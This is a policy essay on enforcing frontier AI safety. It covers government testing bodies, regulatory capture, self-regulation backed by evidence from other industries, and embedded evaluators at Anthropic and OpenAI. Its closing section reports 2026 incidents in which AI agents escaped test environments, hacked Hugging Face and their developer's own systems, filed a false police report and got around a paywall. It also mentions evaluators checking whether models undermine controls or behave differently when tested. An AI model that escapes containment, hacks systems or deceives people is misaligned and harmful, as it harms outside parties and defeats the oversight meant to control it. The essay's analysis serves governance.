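Britain has done better at hiring technical staff. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had about 250 staff by August 2025, including about 90 in technical jobs, and now reports more than 100 technical staff. It can pay more than the civil service usually does and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute tests models and does research, but unlike the AI Office it is not a regulator.

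Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The think tank IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million. The center hired a director in April and fired him within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has filled in since then.

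The center's funding may rise from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year under a plan in *Budget updates and discussion* (2026), from NIST, the center's parent institute. FedScoop reported that Representative Obernolte proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

By the estimates used earlier, Anthropic spends about $4.5 million an hour on compute and infrastructure, and at most about 6% of that goes to safety research. The table shows how long Anthropic takes to spend as much as each public budget.

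| Public body | Annual budget | Time for Anthropic to spend as much on compute | Time to spend as much on safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, now | $10 million | 2 hours | At least 1.5 days |
| CAISSI, NIST's plan for 2027 | $28 million | 6 hours | At least 4 days |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | 18 hours | At least 12 days |
| CAISSI, Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 22 hours | At least 15 days |

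The compute column overstates the problem, since a regulator has to test models but not train them or serve customers. Testing still takes a lot of compute. In July the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A regulator without enough money may therefore conclude that models are safer than they are.

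The third premise describes the United States and, to a lesser extent, the EU fairly well today. But Britain built a large technical team in about two years, which suggests that the obstacles are mainly pay, hiring rules and budgets, all of which governments can change. The small number of frontier developers also helps. Khan thinks that with only about five, the government could run assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

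### How a state can find out

A regulator can demand documents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The office also asked developers whose models pose systemic risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers, about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

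Documents are easy to obtain, but they contain only what the company found out and wrote down. Officials also have to know what to ask for. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

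A state that tests models itself can find things the company missed. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the British institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, then turning to a custom algorithm when it refused. Governments can also get tests from outside. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, developed with CAISSI.

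Regulators can also gain expertise by bringing in people from outside. In a secondment, a company or university lends an expert to the regulator for a fixed period, which avoids slow recruitment. But someone on loan from a developer may hesitate to offend the employer they will return to. The British institute has instead hired people outright, including its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind.

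Protected reports from employees are the best way to learn what a company is hiding. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers. It has also opened channels for the public and for companies that build on the developers' models. An employee may know that a test failed and which file contains the result. Once the employee reports this, the office can demand the file, so even a small team of regulators can obtain evidence it would not have thought to ask for.

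Together these methods could give a well-staffed regulator enough knowledge to decide most cases within weeks. That may still be too slow if the law lets a developer go ahead while the regulator is still deciding. Under OpenAI's proposal, the federal center would have to evaluate models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release its model if the center missed the deadline. Khan points out that the strength of the requirement would then depend on the center's capacity to keep up.

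### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The federal government has made testing before release voluntary. President Trump was due to sign an order on such testing on May 21 but canceled, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed a version without a ceremony less than two weeks later.

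The Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The tests do not cover biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, except where hacking is involved.

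A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get early access to help secure critical infrastructure. The order also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

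If a test goes badly, officials can share the result with the developer and start repairing the systems most at risk. They cannot use the order to stop the release, because it rules out creating "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can also decline to take part. To restrict a model, the government would need another law, such as the export controls it applied to two of Anthropic's models ten days later.

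As with Warner's Secure AI Act, the early warning is most useful against hacking. It is much less useful for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because nobody can protect the population against a pathogen in 30 days.

### Regulatory capture

A regulator that knows enough may still use its knowledge badly. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to put the interests of the companies it oversees above the public's. It can happen without bribery if the companies write the rules, supply the information and methods the regulator relies on, or offer its staff their next jobs.

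In November, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would include outside testing and a government power to block risky training. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who praised the White House accord, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). When made against an industry proposal, this charge usually means that a leading company wants rules it can meet more easily than its rivals can.

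In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a similar suspicion about Amodei's September essay. He grants that Amodei is sincere but thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its competitors to adopt testing and auditing that it already does. He also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. He concludes that AI executives should not shape the rules for their own industry, however good their intentions.

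Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause, which gives Karpf some support on the second point. The first point is a weaker objection, because a rule can suit the company that proposed it and still be good. A power to block models would also apply to Anthropic's own. If the problem is companies' influence over the rules, the accord Sacks supports is worse, because its signatories write their own controls. Unlike Sacks, Karpf concludes that the state, including the Federal Trade Commission, should be more aggressive.

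Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. Karpf's best argument is about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal.

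But a fifth of $400,000 is $80,000, near the middle of the range the AI Office was advertising. A public official who hopes to work for a developer has much the same reason to go easy on it as a private auditor does. Unlike an auditor, though, a regulator cannot be dismissed by the developer and replaced with a more lenient one. Higher pay and a waiting period before officials can join a company they oversaw would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, although a waiting period might also put off some recruits.

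Regulators will find it harder to avoid relying on companies' expertise. Under OpenAI's proposal, the federal center would develop its tests with the companies it evaluates and update its standards as the technology changes. Khan warns that such a body is "continuously open to influence by the most technically capable party before it", which will usually be a developer. She recommends the ordinary procedure for binding federal rules, in which an agency publishes its proposal, accepts comments from anyone and explains each change. This makes industry influence easier to see, but revising the rules takes longer.

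A government can also weaken its own regulator. In June, a *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cited reports that the American center had been told to stop publishing its test findings. By November, the center had stopped publishing them. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to two White House officials. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. None of this shows that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders cannot check findings the center does not publish.

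### A power the state could abuse

A government could also use its powers to punish a company it dislikes. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute called the June order a step in the right direction, but told O'Brien that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent". He worried that the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

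The order gives officials little power to abuse, because developers take part voluntarily. A legal power to block models would make the risk of abuse much greater. If delay costs a developer $100 million a week, the illustrative figure used earlier, an official could do serious damage just by deciding slowly. The threat of delay alone might persuade a company to give way in an unrelated dispute.

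Secrecy makes this kind of abuse harder to detect. The June export restriction on Anthropic's models may have been a sensible response to their hacking abilities, but if the evidence was classified, people outside the government would have trouble telling a sound security decision from a reprisal. A statute could set out the grounds for a block in advance, require officials to give the developer written reasons, and make them lift the block after a fixed period unless a judge with access to the classified evidence extends it. Those rules would also make it harder for officials to approve a favored company's model after it failed the same test.

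## Company enforcement under outside supervision

A developer knows its own models best but has reasons to be lenient with itself, while a regulator often has too few staff to check those models. Other industries have tried to address this by leaving much of the enforcement to companies, under an outside body that monitors and can punish them. People often call all such arrangements self-regulation, although the arrangements divide the five tasks of enforcement very differently.

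### Four ways to divide the tasks

John Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation in 1982 and developed it with Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The state orders each company to write safety rules that suit its own business, and a regulator approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The company also sets up an internal compliance group to inspect its work. If managers overrule the group, its head must tell the regulator. The state can punish the company for breaking approved rules as if the state had written them.

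Ayres and Braithwaite also described a pyramid of sanctions. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion and moves up only if the company does not cooperate, first to warning letters, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties, license suspension and finally license revocation. Most cases should end near the bottom, because a company that has received a warning knows what could come next. This suits a regulator with few staff, but only if companies fear the sanctions at the top. Under SB 53 the heaviest sanction is a fine too small to deter a large developer, whereas the European Commission can start by requesting documents and go as far as ordering a model off the market.

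Management-based regulation is easy to confuse with company enforcement under outside supervision. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) defines it by the stage at which the law intervenes. A management-based rule intervenes at the planning stage, by requiring a company to study its own risks and plan how to control them. American meat plants, for example, have to identify each step where contamination could get in, set a limit for that step and keep records. Other rules tell a company how to act, for example by installing a certain filter, or limit the result, such as how much it may pollute. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules where companies differ too much for one technical rule and regulators cannot easily measure the result. Frontier AI fits both conditions fairly well.

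Enforced self-regulation differs from management-based regulation mainly in requiring a regulator to approve the company's rules. SB 53 is mostly management-based, because no regulator has to approve a developer's framework. The European code of practice sets more demanding standards for the plan's content. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that under the code, developers define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, include at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might pass the highest. China requires public-facing models to pass a security assessment before release, but its rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China also require frameworks for catastrophic risk.

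A self-regulatory organization (SRO) moves most enforcement work from the individual company to a body that the whole industry pays for. The usual American example is FINRA, which polices more than 3,000 securities brokers. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes how it works. Brokers must join FINRA to trade. FINRA writes their rules, inspects them, investigates suspected violations, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can reverse its decisions, and a broker who loses at the SEC can appeal to a federal court. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

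Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a fourth arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete on price and the quality of their methods, and the government can revoke the license of any regulator whose clients cause too much harm.

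| Task | Enforced self-regulation | Management-based regulation | Self-regulatory organization | Licensed private regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Company, with the regulator's approval | State requires a plan, company writes it | Industry body, with the agency's approval | State sets outcomes, private regulator writes the detail |
| Detecting a breach | Company's compliance group, which the regulator audits | Company's records, which inspectors check | Industry body's examiners | Private regulator |
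| Judging it | Compliance group, then regulator or court | Regulator or court | Industry body, with appeal to the agency and courts | Private regulator, which the state oversees |
| Sanctioning it | Company first, then the state | State | Industry body, or the agency | Private regulator, or the state |
| Correcting it | Company, on the compliance group's orders | Company, by changing its plan or conduct | Company, on the industry body's orders | Company, on the private regulator's orders |

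The government is supposed to judge licensed private regulators by results, which is difficult when the harm they are meant to prevent is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a good regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a bad one's have a 5% chance (both figures are invented). After five years, the good regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record, but the bad one still has a 77% chance, so the government would learn very little from either record. Thomas points out that the government would have to run its own tests to learn more, repeating work the private regulators had already done.

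### Who chooses and pays the checker

The best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Gujarat required polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air. The researchers had the emissions measured again and found that 59% did.

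The trial covered 473 factories for two years. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the pollution limit. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the cut came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

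The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot tell us how much each of them contributed. But a simple calculation shows why choosing and paying matter so much. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $5 million a year from an AI developer. It expects to keep the client for five more years if it reports that all is well, and to lose it otherwise. An honest bad report then costs the firm $25 million. If the state rechecks one audit in ten, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $250 million to keep the firm honest, which is probably more than many audit firms could pay. If the state assigns the auditor and a pool pays it, the firm loses nothing by being honest, and even a small penalty is enough. (These numbers are also invented.)

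### Rules that nobody enforces

In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association started a program called Responsible Care, a few years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes on pollution, accidents and other subjects, but the program had no independent inspectors and no real penalties.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using federal records of toxic releases from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. Once the program was running, members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies chose whether to join, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. King and Lenox suspected that some poor performers had joined to benefit from the program's reputation without doing the work it required.

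Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger complicate this. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that joining the voluntary code raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that joining cut accidents by more than two-thirds. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its staff, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. So a voluntary code may work well when the company would suffer most of the harm. An AI developer probably would if its model weights were stolen, but not if a stranger used its model to make a pathogen.

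Compulsory planning has worked better. Fourteen American states required factories to plan how they would reduce toxic pollution, without setting how much they had to cut. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 factories and found that toxic releases fell further in those states than elsewhere. The effect wore off after around six years, perhaps because the factories had already made the cheap improvements.

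The nuclear industry is the most encouraging example of companies checking one another. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, a team of institute staff and engineers from other operators spends about two weeks at each plant and grades it. The institute does not publish the grades, but chief executives see them at a meeting with their peers, and the industry's mutual insurer charges badly graded plants more. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the mid-1990s. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter after the accident, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the institute alone.

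Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), thought it needed the commission's backing. The institute had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner had not changed enough. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

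AI developers might find inspections by their peers harder to adopt than nuclear operators did. Most power companies had regional monopolies, so an engineer visiting from another company could not use what he learned to take customers. They also expected to suffer if any of them had another serious accident. AI developers may share some of that fear, but they compete for the same customers and staff, and a visitor from a rival could learn things worth billions of dollars.

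### When the company's own staff do the checking

Large banks have calculated much of their own risk since the international rules known as Basel II took effect in the late 2000s. A bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default, and the estimate helps determine how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. Supervisors approve the bank's models, but capital is expensive, so the bank saves money whenever its model makes a loan look safer.

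In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined loans by German banks. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had estimated. Yet the banks charged higher interest on the loans that looked safer under their models, which suggests that they knew the true risk and understated it to the regulator.

In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking rules, had 32 banks assess the same borrowers. Differences between the banks' models could move a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points. In 2017 the committee set a floor that requires a bank using its own models to count its assets as at least 72.5% as risky as the standard formula would. An AI regulator could similarly require a common test alongside a developer's own, and limit how far a more favorable result from the developer's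 test can override it.

Company enforcement under outside supervision failed badly in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers' employees certify aircraft on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed about 1,500 of these employees, and an FAA office of around 45 people oversaw them. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when new flight-control software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. According to the House transportation committee's final report (2020), some of the employees working on the FAA's behalf knew this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of these employees said they had experienced possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and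 2019, that killed 346 people.

| Case | Who chose the checker | Who paid | Regulator behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Yes, but misinformed | Auditors passed most factories that were over the limit |
| Gujarat, trial | Random assignment | Central pool | Yes, and engineers repeated some measurements | 80% fewer false passes, less pollution |
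| Responsible Care | No independent checker | Members | None for the codes | Members cut pollution more slowly, but had fewer accidents |
| Nuclear operators | The industry's institute | All operators | Yes, with power to close a plant | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns |
| Bank models | The bank, with the supervisor's approval of its models | The bank | Yes, but unable to see most of the bias | Banks understated their risks |
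| 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA rules | Boeing | Yes, but with too few staff | Staff did not pass on a serious danger |

Industry-funded inspection seems workable, since nuclear operators fund their own inspectors. It becomes a problem when the company under inspection can stop the money or replace the inspector. Having a regulator is not enough either. German bank supervisors and the FAA had strong legal powers but relied on information from the companies they supervised, whereas in Gujarat someone repeated the measurements to check them.

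### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside testers usually saw an AI model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A model can do harm while the developer is still using it internally. Much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with the access of an employee.

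Anthropic and OpenAI both promised this in September 2026. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce (which investigates how AI systems behave) and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models).

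| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Limited to a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Length | Eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Veto over findings | None | None, since the assessors publish independently |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them, in categories set in advance | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
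| Delays | METR published a week after its stay ended | OpenAI can ask for a delay |

METR's terms clearly give it better access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. During its first assessment, METR held about fifteen staff interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Few outsiders could have estimated that even roughly from public information.

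Anthropic decides for itself whether something falls into a category it can redact. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's account of what it shows.

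In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. On December 4, White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British office, refused in a letter but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that will protect it. That seems right if the committee can keep the report confidential. Bank supervisors routinely see confidential data, and a law could give an AI regulator the same right.

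OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo has six people looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or OpenAI's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot is much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

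Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what its access did and did not allow, and it has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) says that by December 4, Apollo was reporting that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo said this might leave it unable to determine whether models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. Without the right to disclose such limits, a report that found no problems might have led readers to conclude that the models were safe.

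Outside access can lead to real changes. In 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the company then widened it.

### Do the evaluators pass the tests?

Both companies chose their own evaluators, so neither arrangement passes the test of independent selection. The White House accord's auditor layer has the same weakness.

METR is fairly independent of AI developers financially. It is funded by donations and does not accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic gave it free use of the models for the assessment but did not pay it. METR still depends on developers for access, which it cannot buy elsewhere, and an evaluator that angers one developer might worry about losing access to the others as well.

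Accenture, the consulting firm, is in a weaker position, and of all these arrangements, its deal with Anthropic looks most like the old system in Gujarat. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI. Anthropic's share would come to $200 million a year, twenty times the current budget of the federal government's AI testing center. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pool or from the government. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It therefore depends on Anthropic for both fees and a product its staff use, while Anthropic has an interest in keeping Accenture as a customer.

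No regulator backs any of the evaluators. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could complain publicly but could not force Anthropic to restore it. Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, partly for this reason. He adds that METR has too few people and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that METR might have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

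METR has no power to enforce anything, but it seems useful as a source of information. Its first assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, while the European AI Office's safety unit would have about eight for each leading developer. Even so, a few people with inside access may learn more than eight who read documents. METR has also published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* raised doubts about the threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

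Another objection, raised by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that developers do not make standard claims about loss of control that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure the danger. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but an AI evaluator has to make up much of the method. Cotra worries that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" before the science can support it. She wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards, which is hard to do if most of the best evidence is redacted.

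This objection is strongest for judgments about how dangerous a model is. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the test it promised, or whether its monitoring covers all its internal agents. Illinois could start with these simpler checks when its audit duty takes effect in 2028, and move on to harder ones as auditing methods improve.

Several changes would make evaluation more like the systems that worked. A public body could assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a levy on all large developers. It could receive the full report even when the public gets a redacted one, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. Developers would need the body's consent to end an evaluator's access. Anthropic and its chief executive, Amodei, want the state to take on some of this. In November Amodei included compulsory embedded evaluators in his outline for legislation,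 and Anthropic has set itself a December 15 deadline to propose how governments could support them.

### A self-regulatory body for AI

A single self-regulatory organization (SRO) could do all this. Thomas proposes that Congress create a new agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join an SRO that the agency supervises. He would build the SRO on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included every major American developer except xAI when he wrote in April 2026. The SRO would cover only catastrophic risks.

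If a member company's new model scored above a set level on the body's test for biological risk, the company would have to complete further tests before releasing it. If those results were bad, the company would have to fix the model or withhold it. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model and fine the company. If the body failed to act, the government agency could go to court itself. Minor changes to the tests would take effect at once, but the agency would have a period to reverse them.

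The proposal would ease the race between developers by holding them all to the same rules. Because fees would fund the body, it could match industry salaries. FINRA, which is funded by the industry it oversees, has a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's. The proposal would also do well on the tests from other industries, since no developer could choose its inspector or cut off the inspector's pay, and an agency would oversee the whole system.

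Competition law is one of the main reasons to do this by statute. The Sherman Act bars agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products could violate it even if the purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. AI developers can probably share test methods without much legal risk. A joint promise to test every model for three weeks would be riskier, and an agreement to limit computing power or hold back releases would be riskier still.

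Congress can remove this antitrust risk by giving the body its powers by statute and having an agency supervise it, as it did for securities. This would be harder for a state. In a 2015 case about North Carolina's dental board, the Supreme Court held that a state board run by members of the trade it regulates is immune from federal antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A Californian self-regulatory organization would therefore need state officials who understood its decisions well enough to review them.

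An exemption can also protect ordinary collusion. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The dealers' self-regulatory body, FINRA's predecessor, had not stopped them. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, with seats for the public. A body that can tell AI developers when to release their models should have no power over prices, and the agency should be able to read its minutes.

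Capture is a bigger danger for an AI body than for FINRA, which oversees brokers. FINRA's budget is roughly $430,000 per member firm, and no single small broker matters much to it. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, including some of the most powerful companies in the world, and Thomas would give each a seat on the board. Directors from rival companies might be too lenient with one another, since each will need a favorable decision someday, or too harsh, since each week of delay to a rival's model could be worth $100 million to its competitors. Independent directors could make up the majority, as at FINRA, and the panels that decide on individual models could exclude members. Thomas responds that a small membership also makes the body easier for the agency and the public to watch.

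The Constitution may limit how quickly the AI SRO could act. American courts do not let private organizations exercise government power without a public agency in control. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. For this reason, Thomas would give the agency supervising the AI SRO the final say over its rules and sanctions. The SRO would reduce the government's need for expertise, but if it had to wait for the agency before suspending a dangerous model, the agency would still need its own technical staff, ready to decide within days.

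Thomas thinks a self-regulatory organization has the best political chances of any binding scheme, because industry would help write one national set of rules and safety advocates would get rules with real penalties. Senators could not agree on a comparable bargain in September.

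## The agent breaches of 2026 as a test case

A self-regulatory body for AI is still a proposal, but one event in the summer of 2026 tested both company and state enforcement. In July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to a complaint the California Office of the Attorney General filed in November. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21.

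Hugging Face was one of several targets. Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026) describes a Florida court filing that also lists an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and access to a Medicare statistics portal in Australia. California alleges that swarms of agents also broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

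Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Four American nonprofits sued five developers on November 12, and their complaint adds two incidents from press reports. In one, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report, and in the other, Claude got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

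The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Florida filing cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Both figures could be right, since many of the incidents under investigation may turn out to be trivial. No one appears to have been physically hurt.

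### Which rules applied

California says OpenAI did not follow its own policies on monitoring and secure testing. OpenAI had made binding security commitments to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. One was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a Shopifreaks newsletter item that relays a Politico report.

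The cover page of California's complaint cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, so the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case, but it can also win without one.

SB 53 is poorly suited to this case. It may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, since nobody appears to have been hurt, and a fine would not make the company fix the problem. California wants a court order requiring the company to end the danger, which a judge can issue in a public nuisance case.

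In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the breaches at all. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, traces the problem to three definitions:

- A general-purpose AI model does not include a model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market.
- A provider is a company that places such a model on the market under its own name.
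- Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time.

Read literally, these mean that a developer has no duty to evaluate a model, secure it or report serious incidents until it releases the model. OpenAI was still experimenting with the models that attacked Hugging Face.

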